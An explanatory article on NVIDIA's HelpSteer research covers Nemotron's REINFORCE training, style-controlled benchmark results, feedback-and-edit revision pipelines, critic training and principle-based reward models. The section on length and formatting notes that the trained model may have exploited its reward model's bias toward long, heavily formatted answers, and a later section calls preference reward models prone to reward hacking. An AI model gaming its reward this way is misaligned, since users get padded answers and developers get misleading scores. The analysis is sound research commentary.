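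For each prompt, the assistant writes four answers. The reward for an answer is the reward model's score minus a small penalty for moving away from the original assistant. If $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, training compares it with the average of the other three:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The update makes an answer more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the four rewards are −4, −6, −7 and −7. The first answer's $A_i$ is +2.67, because the other three rewards average −6.67. The second answer's $A_i$ is 0, and the last two answers each have an $A_i$ of −1.33.

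Adding the same number to all four rewards wouldn't change these values. This method is therefore well suited to Bradley–Terry reward models, whose scores have no fixed level from one prompt to the next. In PPO, the critic has to learn the expected level for each prompt. Wang and colleagues think the critic's errors made PPO less stable and explain its weaker results.

| Assistant | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Mean answer length (characters) |
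|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| + DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| + PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| + REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.74 | 57.5 | 79.3 | 1,752 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8.81 | 52.4 | 79.2 | 1,620 |

NVIDIA released the REINFORCE version as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. On 1 October 2024 it ranked first on all three benchmarks, ahead of better-known models. It could also count the r's in "strawberry" by listing the letters one at a time, a task many assistants got wrong at the time.

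REINFORCE scored 26 points higher than PPO on Arena Hard, although both used the same reward model and prompts. REINFORCE has no critic, but that may not be the only reason for the gap. It also generated four times as many answers at each training step and used 64 node-hours (with eight GPUs per node), compared with 50 for PPO. The team had trouble finding settings that worked for PPO, so a better-tuned version might have come closer.

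The choice of reward model also affected the results. PPO with the older HelpSteer2 reward model gave an Arena Hard score of 49.3, lower than the assistant's score before training. The newer reward model used preference labels and a better starting model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone. With DPO, pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings gave a score of 47.7, compared with 52.8 for the separately collected preferences with the regular loss.

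### Length, formatting and human votes

The REINFORCE version's answers are 27% longer than the original assistant's, which is a reason to doubt part of its gain. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on all three benchmarks, and only AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. Because the score on that benchmark still rose from 38.1 to 57.6, Wang and colleagues think the extra text is probably useful. They also warn that the judge may be weaker than the models it compares and may not judge their answers reliably.

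The longer answers probably don't reflect what the annotators wanted, because DPO, which learns directly from their preferences, made answers shorter than the original assistant's. RM-Bench results showed that the reward model favoured long or heavily formatted answers. REINFORCE optimised that model's scores more effectively than PPO did and may have exploited this weakness.

Correcting for style gives an estimate of how much this mattered. LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, developed a ranking that adjusts for an answer's length and its number of headings, bold passages and list items. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* applied the same correction to Arena Hard in November 2024.

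| Assistant | Arena Hard | With style control | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 84.9 | 71.0 | 869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 55.7 | 51.8 | 628 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 69.3 | 67.1 | 658 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.2 | 69.9 | 696 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 79.3 | 82.2 | 567 |

The correction reduces NVIDIA's improvement over the original assistant from 29.2 to 19.2 points. That is still a large gain for a model of the same size, and well beyond the margins of error. The comparisons with other models change more. Nemotron falls from 5.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 11.2 below it, and its lead over Meta's much larger 405-billion-parameter model shrinks from 15.6 points to 3.9.

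The 19 points are a rough estimate of the gain in substance. Style control may remove some of that gain, since an answer can be longer because it covers more of what the user asked. Some of the 19 points may also come from style, since the control doesn't adjust for other habits that raise GPT-4's scores, such as a confident or friendly tone.

Tests with fixed answers show hardly any change in the model's knowledge or abilities. In NVIDIA's own before-and-after comparison, the score for general knowledge (MMLU) went from 82.2% to 82.4%, and the score for school mathematics (GSM8K) from 91.6% to 90.9%. The score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 80.5% to 83.5%, or about five of its 164 problems. More than half of Arena Hard's prompts involve coding, so a large gain in programming ability should have shown up there. REINFORCE seems mainly to have improved how the assistant presents and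 completes its answers, without damaging what it had learned before.

Opper's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Instruct 70B* lists independent results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, including 69% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 47% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 17% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. It ranks the model 396th of 525, mostly because newer models have advanced so far. It gives no matching scores for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so these results don't show whether the training helped or hurt.

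Human voters rated the model less highly than GPT-4 did. According to NVIDIA's model page, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct*, it had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1267 on 24 October 2024, with a margin of error of 7 points, and ranked ninth, or 26th with style control. Ninth place was a strong result for an open 70-billion-parameter model, but lower than its first place on three automatic benchmarks had suggested. The drop to 26th also indicates that length and formatting won votes from people as well as from the automatic judge.

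## Written feedback and edited responses

A correctness rating of 2 can mean that an answer mixes true and false information, but it doesn't show which sentence is false, so anyone fixing the answer has to find the error again. HelpSteer3 therefore includes written feedback that describes the problem and human edits that correct it. Wang and colleagues used this data to train two models, one that reviews an answer and one that revises it before the user sees it.

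### Reviewers and editors

Annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences (50 to 250 words) of feedback on each response. They began by saying how helpful the response was (not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly), so every piece of feedback includes a five-point rating. They wrote in English even when the response was in another language.

The released data covers 81,642 answers, two in each of 40,821 conversations, with up to three pieces of feedback per answer. The average piece has 438 characters, or roughly 75 words, which is not far above the minimum. Feedback on code is longer, averaging 519 characters, probably because annotators could point to concrete faults. The contracts with the annotation companies excluded tasks that needed more than 2,000 words, so the data doesn't cover very long answers, where written feedback should matter most.

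Written feedback also lets other people check a judgement. In the JavaScript example from NVIDIA's catalogue page, one annotator rated the first answer only slightly helpful, saying that it didn't limit the input to 20 words or reverse them, but the code does both. If the annotator had given only a number, nobody could have told whether the rating was harsh or mistaken.

A separate group of annotators then edited some of the answers. Because different reviewers may notice different problems, each editor received three pieces of feedback, chosen because their verdicts agreed most closely. The team left out answers that most reviewers considered perfect, which needed no editing, and those that most considered not helpful at all, which needed a complete rewrite. The editors produced 14,461 edited answers. Editing made code answers about a third longer on average, probably because editors added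 comments and handled special cases. In the other subsets, the average length changed by less than 100 characters.

Editors also summarised their changes. The team had Llama 3.3 70B compare each summary with the feedback and removed any feedback that the editor seemed to have ignored, because training on it would have taught a model to ignore feedback too.

### Good and bad edits

NVIDIA did not initially make clear to its vendor that editors had to follow the feedback, and some changed whatever they thought needed changing. The vendor later had some of these answers edited again. 3,274 answers therefore have both a "bad" edit, which departs from the feedback, and a "good" edit, which follows it.

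In one example, a user types only "Tourism marriage", and the model explains destination weddings in eight numbered points. One reviewer finds the point about "unique experiences" too generic to include. The good edit only deletes that point. The bad edit, which some users would probably prefer, deletes it too, but also removes a point about the local economy and adds advice about vendor prices and holding a symbolic ceremony abroad.

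Following the feedback doesn't guarantee a true answer either. In another example, the model has invented a maker for a chewing gum called Power Gum, and apologises when the user objects. One reviewer explains that Power Gum is a fishing accessory. The good edit adds the fishing product but again names the disputed company as the gum's maker, while the bad edit says the model doesn't know who makes the gum.

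There was still good reason to favour edits that followed the feedback, because when the team examined disagreements between editors and reviewers, the reviewers were right much more often. Editors had an incentive to overlook problems that took a lot of work to fix. Their bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, which fits the team's suggestion that deleting text is easier than writing it.

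### A draft, a review and a revision

The system uses three models. Any language model can write the draft. The feedback and edit models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct fine-tuned on the human feedback and the human edits respectively. In the basic setup, an answer goes through four steps.

1. The first model writes a draft.
2. The feedback model writes ten reviews of it, with some randomness so that they differ.
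3. The system discards reviews that call the draft perfectly helpful and picks up to three of the others at random.
4. The edit model reads the conversation, the draft and the chosen reviews, and writes a new version.

Suppose a user asks how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the draft response is "Multiply the temperature by 1.8 and add 30." The draft, reviews and revision in this example are invented, and the reviews are shorter than real ones.

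| Review | Use |
|---|---|
| "The response is partially helpful. The method is right, but the number to add is 32, not 30." | Corrects the mistake |
| "The response is mostly helpful. It is clear, but a worked example would help." | Adds an example |
| "The response is mostly helpful. It is short and easy to follow." | Passes the filter but suggests no change |
| "The response is perfectly helpful. It gives the formula the user wanted." | Discarded |

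The edit model might then write, "Multiply the temperature by 1.8 and add 32. For example, 20 °C is 20 × 1.8 + 32 = 68 °F." But with ten reviews, the random choice could miss the only one that mentions the error. Many real reviews are also like the third one. Wang and colleagues estimated that the basic setup gave the edit model only about two useful reviews per draft.

### Why the edit model needed reinforcement learning

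After fine-tuning alone, the edit model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear problems. This is probably because fine-tuning measures errors token by token. If a human editor changes 10 tokens in a 200-token answer, a model that always copies the next token from the draft predicts the other 190 correctly, so copying gives a low loss. When the model later writes an edit by itself, it may copy the whole draft.

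*Feedback Friction* (2025) reports similar behaviour in models without this training. They fail to incorporate external feedback fully, and changing how they sample answers helps only modestly. The paper suggests fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as the next step, but in NVIDIA's case fine-tuning did not solve the problem and may have made copying more likely.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained an edit reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each training pair matched a good edit with either a bad edit or the unchanged draft, in equal numbers. They then used this reward model to score the edit model's outputs while training it with REINFORCE, the algorithm also used to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. After this training, the edit model stopped returning unchanged drafts.

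Arena Hard scores rose from 86.4 to 87.0 and MT Bench scores from 9.12 to 9.16, while AlpacaEval 2 scores fell from 64.4 to 62.8. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance. The drafts came from a strong model, so leaving some of them unedited may have done little harm.

### Gains depend on the draft

As of March 2025, the basic setup improved Arena Hard scores for all four draft models below. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team used the edit model without reinforcement learning.

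| Draft model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 85.0 to 87.0 | 57.6 to 62.8 | 8.98 to 9.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 62.4 to 74.8 | 35.0 to 36.9 | 8.29 to 9.07 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 47.5 to 76.2 | 55.9 to 54.1 | 8.42 to 8.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.3 to 34.0 | 20.9 to 19.8 | 7.43 to 8.16 |

On Arena Hard, Llama 3.3's gain exceeds the margin of error, but Nemotron's does not. The feedback and edit models were also built from Llama 3.3, so a more capable reviewer can't explain its improvement.

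Part of Gemma's gain of almost 29 points on Arena Hard may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. Gemma's answers became 48% longer, and its score fell slightly on AlpacaEval 2, the only one of the three benchmarks that corrects for length.

Editing is a poor way to fix a very weak draft. The edited answers from Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.0 on Arena Hard, well below the 62.4 that Llama 3.3 70B gets when it answers directly. Using 8-billion-parameter feedback and edit models lowered the scores of both Llama 3.1 8B and Nemotron.

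### Is the feedback necessary?

Wang and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In all the rows below, the initial drafts are Nemotron's.

| Setup | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Trained feedback and edit models | 9.16 | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
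| The same, without reinforcement learning | 9.12 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 2,284 |
| Edit model trained without feedback | 9.14 | 67.4 | 84.5 | 2,534 |
| Trained feedback, Nemotron edits | 8.94 | 66.2 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
| Nemotron reviews and edits its own draft | 9.11 | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest test of feedback, since neither edit model had reinforcement learning. Without feedback, the edit model did better on AlpacaEval 2, which has mostly easy prompts, but worse on Arena Hard. The team concludes that targeted feedback helps with difficult tasks and isn't needed for simple ones. This is plausible, but the difference on Arena Hard is only 1.9 points and the margins of error overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, the full system scored lowest of the five ways of revising an answer.

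Nemotron's reviews of its own drafts were four to five times as long as the trained model's and often included requests for more detail, which explains why the answers were much longer. Self-review improved scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT Bench but not on Arena Hard, so it helped on easy and moderately difficult prompts.

When editing, Nemotron also sometimes introduced its revision with "Here's the edited response:", described its plans, or offered several alternatives. This would confuse a user who never saw the draft. A specially trained edit model avoids these problems, which may matter as much as its ability to improve the content.

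### More drafts and more feedback

Inference-time scaling means spending more computation on each answer, for example by generating several drafts, reviews or edits and keeping the best result. A common version, called best of N, generates N drafts and uses a reward model to choose one. Wang and colleagues made their selections with the HelpSteer2 reward model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench. They increased the numbers of drafts, reviews and edits separately.

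| Quantity increased | Arena Hard with 2 | Arena Hard with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, without editing | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Drafts, each edited once | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Useful reviews of one draft | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Edits based on the same reviews | 88.4 | 89.6 |

To get more useful reviews, the team generated four times as many as it needed and ranked them by how many words such as "however", "lack" and "improve" they contained. This is a crude test for criticism, but it doesn't require another model.

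Combining eight drafts with 16 useful reviews per draft raised the score to 91.0, compared with 88.5 for choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts. The same reward model made the final choice in both cases, so this is the best evidence that feedback and editing improve results beyond selection alone. Replacing that reward model with a newer one raised the score to 92.7, but the team did not report a best-of-16 score with the newer model, so 92.7 and 88.5 aren't directly comparable.

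According to the paper, the 91.0 setup uses about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer, similar to best of 16. That figure seems to count only the eight drafts and eight edits. To get 16 useful reviews for each draft, the system generated 64, for a total of 512 reviews. If they were as long as the human feedback, they added as much text as several dozen answers. Best of N with the same total computation might have narrowed the gap. Speed is less of a problem, because the system can generate all the drafts at once, then all the reviews, then all the edits. Wang and colleagues estimate that users would wait about twice as long as for an ordinary answer.

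On 5 March 2025, the score of 92.7 was above those of two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek R1 (92.3) and OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4), though the lead over R1 was too small to be meaningful. By 18 March, NVIDIA had reached 93.4 by using the system with a newer 49-billion-parameter model, which scored 88.3 without it.

### What people preferred

Wang and colleagues also ran a small test with human judges instead of an automatic one, comparing Nemotron's ordinary answers with those of the scaled-up system on 50 general prompts. Three in-house annotators judged each pair, and the order of the two answers was not fixed. Excluding six prompts for which at least one annotator rejected both answers left 44.

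| Judgement of the system's answer | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Better | 16, of which 13 only slightly |
| About the same | 21 |
| Worse | 7, of which 6 only slightly |

The annotators most often attributed the improvements to accuracy, coherence and concision. This is encouraging because a judge's preference for longer answers couldn't produce this result. But the test is too small to be conclusive. If a coin toss had decided each of the 23 clear preferences, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. The test also didn't include code, unlike Arena Hard.

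### Teaching a model to skip the revision

Running the system on every question takes a lot of compute, so the team tried distillation, which trains a model to produce the improved answers directly. They used the scaled-up system to answer more than 22,000 opening prompts from the feedback data, then fine-tuned three models on those answers.

| Model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean answer length (characters) |
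|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.3 to 55.5 | 20.9 to 41.5 | 1,320 to 3,380 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 62.4 to 88.8 | 35.0 to 61.6 | 1,828 to 2,838 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 85.0 to 88.4 | 57.6 to 61.3 | 2,200 to 2,508 |

Llama 3.3 gained 26.4 points on Arena Hard with no increase in computation per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, distillation worked much better than editing its drafts.

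The two Llama models' gains can't all come from feedback and editing, because the models also learned from a better assistant, Nemotron, which wrote the drafts. The paper doesn't include a control experiment that fine-tunes them on Nemotron's unedited answers. Nemotron's own gain of 3.4 points is therefore a better measure of how much the revised answers help, although it also includes the benefit of choosing the best of several drafts. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers became more than two and a half times as long, so style probably accounts for some of its improvement too.

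### Training better critics

NVIDIA's feedback model learned only to imitate human reviews. Later researchers have tried to reward critic models for being right or useful. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, used the HelpSteer3 feedback to train generative reward models. A model can pick the better of two answers half the time by chance, so rewarding only the verdict also rewards bad reasons. On HelpSteer3's validation set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where its verdict was correct. For one smaller reward model, the figure was 44%.

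The Alibaba team therefore gave the model a bonus for agreeing with the human reviewer's reasons. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from the human's and the model's critiques and calculates an F1 score, which is high only if the model makes most of the human's points and adds few others. The model earns the bonus if the score exceeds 0.5 and its verdict is correct. For data without human feedback, another model learns to predict the reward.

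On the HelpSteer3 validation set, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained this way got 73.8% of verdicts right, compared with 71.3% when training rewarded only the verdict. Across seven tests, the average rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports 64.8%, but its individual results don't average to that. The improvement is modest, but the human reasons evidently contain useful information that the preference labels lack.

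*Critique-RL* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced better critics than fine-tuning them to imitate examples. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 7.1 points higher on average with its critics than with fine-tuned ones. On one set of mathematics questions, fine-tuned critics could make the answers worse.

The model that uses the feedback matters as well. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found that larger critics wrote better critiques, but the revised answers improved little more if the reviser stayed the same. Larger revisers gained more from the same critiques. The team then trained a critic by rewarding it only when it identified a real weakness, the reviser followed its advice, and that part of the answer improved. On writing and research tasks, an 8-billion-parameter critic trained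 this way beat a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter models, which gave disappointing results, had learned only by imitation and also had to do the editing, so the two findings are compatible.

Small critics can also help with code. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), trained critics raised six coding agents' solve rates by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and most of the gain came from the critics' training. Most of these agents solved fewer than 22% of the tasks without a critic, so they had much room to improve.

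### Do reasoning models still need a critic?

The drafts in the HelpSteer3 paper came from models that answer directly. An outside reviewer may still be useful for reasoning models, which spend thousands of tokens on a problem and often go back over their work. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that their reasoning contains many reflections that merely confirm the first answer.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist for grading answers, with about ten items on average. When models had to find the faults themselves, five rounds of revision improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.8 points and lowered DeepSeek R1's by 0.1. When told which checklist items they had missed, most large models scored above 90%. Finding faults therefore seems to be harder than fixing them.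 However, a real critic doesn't have the checklist, so the scores above 90% show what perfect feedback could achieve.

An ordinary critic brings much smaller gains. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model review the work of an 8-billion-parameter one, with both reasoning before they answered. The larger model's score on 60 competition mathematics problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. The critique came with a second attempt, and the study did not test a second attempt alone. In a separate test with models that answer directly, the researchers reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, these critiques eliminated the benefit of revision when the model had two or more attempts. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, most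 of the benefit remained.

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), researchers cut off failed attempts by Olmo-3-32B-Think at the first sentence a critique identified as faulty, added the critique, and let the model continue. On problems the model had never solved in eight tries, it succeeded about twice as often as in a control without the critique. However, the critic had seen the correct solution, and the control cut off the reasoning at a fixed point, which may have left some errors in place.

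Wang and colleagues at Alibaba ran the most direct test of HelpSteer3's feedback on a reasoning model. Their critic reviewed answers from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro revised them. Scores rose from 62.9% to 68.4% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 77.1% to 87.2% on the coding test HumanEval+. Much of this gain may come from Gemini, which is far stronger than the model that wrote the drafts, although it was told to change only what the critic asked for. With the same editor and a critic trained without human feedback, the scores were 67.0% and 82.3%, so the human feedback accounts for about 1.4 points in mathematics and 4.9 in coding.

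## Yes-or-no criteria drawn from written feedback

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced Binary Flexible Feedback, in which each judgement is a yes or no on whether a single answer meets a stated principle. The principle can be anything a reader might care about, such as accuracy or the presence of comments in code. The team trained reward models on principles and verdicts that a language model had extracted from the written feedback in HelpSteer3, and hired no annotators to make these judgements.

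The aim was to combine the strengths of human preferences and automatic checks. Preferences cover almost any request, but reward models trained on them are prone to reward hacking. An automatic checker rarely rewards a wrong answer, but it works only when the solution is known. It can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". A language model should recognise that the two are equal, and a stated principle makes clear what it is judging.

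### One answer, one principle, two options

People like answers for different reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that the most popular comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it is usually the most correct. A model trained on votes without the reasons for them has an unclear target. KTO, an earlier training method, also uses single answers labeled good or bad, but the labels don't record why.

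One reason to judge answers singly is that people already write feedback this way. A restaurant review describes one restaurant and seldom compares it with another in detail. Judging answers singly also avoids the position bias that can arise with pairs, where the order of the answers affects the verdict. Wang and colleagues found this bias in RewardAnything, another team's generative reward model. It chose correctly in 77.1% of JudgeBench pairs when the better answer came first, but in only 65.1% when the better answer came second.

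They object to five-point scales because people have different expectations of what deserves a 3 or a 4. They think narrow principles make this worse, because it is hard to tell a concise answer from a very concise one.

This argument is awkward for a team that had built two datasets on five-point scales. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed fairly well once they had clear guidelines and the team had filtered their ratings, and those ratings trained reward models about as well as comparisons did. But NVIDIA had written a description for every point on five scales, which nobody could do for a thousand principles. The objection to scales is therefore stronger for principles than for helpfulness.

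Even with only two options, a strict annotator and a lenient one can draw the line between concise and not concise in different places, so they give opposite labels to an answer that falls between the two lines.

A binary label also doesn't show how fully an answer meets a criterion. An answer with one wrong date gets the same "no" for accuracy as one that is wrong throughout. In the extracted data, 13.8% of principles were only partly met. The team dropped them because words such as "slightly" don't correspond to a definite percentage. It took the low share as a sign that two options are usually enough. But the dropped principles are the borderline cases, and a reward model often has to choose between answers that differ only slightly.

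No experiment directly compared two-level labels with five-level ones. The closest is a model trained on a single principle, helpfulness. An answer was labelled "yes" if all three annotators had called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and "no" if all three had called it slightly helpful or not helpful. This model scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and 71.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5% and 68.9% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same answers. Cutting the scale to two levels did no obvious harm, although a regression model trained on all five levels would have been a better comparison.

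### Extracting the principles

Wang and colleagues turned the feedback into labels in four steps.

1. DeepSeek V3, an open language model, reads one piece of feedback and lists the principles in it. For each principle, it quotes a supporting passage and then answers yes, no or partially.
2. String-matching software checks that the quotation plausibly comes from the feedback. This removed 2.2% of the principles.
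3. The team discards every "helpfulness" principle, since all the feedback opens with an overall verdict on helpfulness, and every principle that an answer only partly met.
4. An embedding model converts the wording of each principle into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar vectors. A principle survives only if every other annotator of the same answer named a similar one, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The maximum, for vectors that point in the same direction, is 1.

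In early checks, when DeepSeek wasn't required to quote a passage, it often produced principles that the feedback didn't support. It receives only the feedback, not the answer, so the labels reflect the reviewer's judgement, including any mistakes.

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the largest number in a list, and three people review the answer. These reviews are invented and shorter than real ones.

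- Reviewer 1: "The response is mostly helpful. The function is accurate, but it has no inline comments."
- Reviewer 2: "The response is mostly helpful. The code is correct, though the explanation is only partly clear."
- Reviewer 3: "The response is partially helpful. The code is accurate, but the explanation is far too long."

| Extracted principle | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Mostly or partially | Discarded as an overall verdict |
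| Accuracy, or correctness | Yes from all three | Kept |
| Clarity | Partially | Discarded as partly met |
| Inline comments | No | Discarded, because only one reviewer mentioned them |
| Conciseness | No | Discarded, because only one reviewer mentioned it |

The only remaining label is that the code is accurate. The reviewers' most specific advice has gone, although none of it was wrong.

The real data shrank in much the same way, from about 1.2 million extracted principles to 100,000, or 33,000 after the team merged the three annotators' versions. An average of 1.27 principles remained per piece of feedback. If this average covers only feedback with at least one remaining principle, about two-thirds of the 81,642 answers dropped out.

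Wang and colleagues accepted this loss to avoid training on one person's opinion. But three people are much more likely to mention accuracy independently than a missing comment on line 5, so the filter tends to keep general principles. The final set has 1,414 distinct wordings, and over half are a single word. The most common words concern clarity, accuracy and relevance. Some wordings are more specific, such as "clarity of guidance" and "avoidance of repetition". Others are near-synonyms, so there are fewer than 1,414 different criteria. The filter also matches principles by name, and the paper doesn't mention checking whether the annotators gave the same verdict.

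Three volunteers judged whether each of 126 labels extracted by DeepSeek followed from the reviewer's feedback. They did not assess whether the reviewer was right about the answer. The majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases, which leaves 14 probable errors. Agreement among the volunteers was moderate, at 0.447 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

### Scoring an answer against a principle

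The simpler of the two reward models is scalar, meaning that it outputs a score without writing an assessment. It starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and reads a conversation, an answer and a principle. Training teaches it to predict "Yes" or "No" as the next word. If $p$ is the probability of "Yes", the reward is

$$R = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) \approx \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2, and 0.99 gives 4.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward has a natural zero, where the model assigns both verdicts equal probability.

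The reward measures how probable the model considers it that an answer meets a criterion, rather than how fully the answer meets it. A score of 4.6 for conciseness means the model assigns a very high probability to the answer being concise, but the answer need not be extremely short. Borderline answers should still score close to zero, so the scores may recover some of the gradation lost in the yes-or-no labels.

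About 65% of the labels are "yes", but this imbalance seems harmless. When the team discarded about half the data to balance the labels within each principle, the RM-Bench score fell from 83.6% to 81.5% and the JudgeBench score didn't change.

The generative version starts from Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-32B. It works through the conversation and the principle step by step before giving its verdict, and the reward uses the same formula. Wang and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Training took 512 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 24 hours for the scalar model. The generative model also takes more than ten seconds per task, while the scalar model takes less than a tenth of a second.

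### Results against Bradley–Terry models

The table compares models trained on principles with models trained on preferences from HelpSteer3. PrincipleBench is a test the team built for this work.

| Reward model | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, scalar | Llama 3.3 70B | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, all subsets | Llama 3.3 70B | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
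| Bradley–Terry, English subsets | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.9 | 73.7 | 89.7 |
| Principles, generative | Qwen3-32B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Preferences, generative | NVIDIA 49B model | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both models learned from the same prompts and answers. The principles model leads by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. Its RM-Bench advantage comes mainly from the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. It got 80.5% of these right, compared with 64.2% for the Bradley–Terry model, and did slightly worse on the easy ones (85.5% against 89.2%). This pattern is consistent with the idea that asking about accuracy reduces the influence of style. However, a Bradley–Terry model trained only on the multilingual subset had already reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, so the lead over the best conventional HelpSteer3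 model is 1.2 points.

The principles model also had extra help during testing, because Wang and colleagues chose a principle for each category of task. Some of their choices gave it information that the Bradley–Terry model didn't have. In RM-Bench's safety category, for example, they used "safety compliance" for requests that an assistant should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" for requests that it should answer, so the principle indicated whether a refusal was appropriate. For JudgeBench's logical reasoning tasks, they used "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with logic. They may have picked it because it scored well.

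They also tested the model with "accuracy of information" as the principle for every task.

| Test | Chosen principles | Accuracy only | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 96.9 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 76.3 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 74.5 | 69.4 | 69.4 |

Most of the JudgeBench advantage disappears when the same principle is used throughout. The remaining two points amount to about seven of the test's 350 pairs. More of the RM-Bench lead remains, at 3.4 points. A developer who knows what matters for a task can reasonably choose a principle for it, but wouldn't normally know in advance which requests should be refused.

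The method also helped less with a smaller model. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the principles version beat Bradley–Terry by only 1.1 points on each benchmark (72.5% against 71.4% on RM-Bench, and 64.0% against 62.9% on JudgeBench).

Training on more labels did not reliably produce a better model. A stricter similarity threshold of 0.9 left about 11,000 labels, and the resulting model scored 81.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. A looser threshold of 0.7 left 95,000 labels but gave a lower JudgeBench score, 72.3%. The default of 0.8 did best on both tests, although a lead of two or three points on JudgeBench could be due to chance.

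The generative model scored 81.4% on JudgeBench, which placed it first on the leaderboard on 24 September 2025, half a percentage point above the previous leader. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench, the highest of the models the team compared, but Skywork AI's 8-billion-parameter model had scored 92.8% two months earlier. The gain over NVIDIA's own generative model is harder to interpret than the scalar result, because the two generative models started from different language models.

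### What PrincipleBench measures

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness, so Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to cover other qualities. Annotators comparing answers for HelpSteer3-Preference had also marked specific faults, such as repetition, irrelevant information, awkward phrasing and the wrong language, but NVIDIA hadn't released these marks. The team took the marks from the validation data, reworded the faults as seven positive principles, and kept only the judgements on which all three annotators agreed. Each of the 487 test items pairs an answer that meets a principle with one that doesn't.

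The scalar principles model scored 91.6%, but the matched Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5% with no principle in its input, a difference of about ten items. An answer that meets one of these principles is usually the better answer overall, so a model can score well by rating overall quality alone. A stricter test would include more pairs in which the better answer fails the principle, such as pairs where an excellent answer repeats itself.

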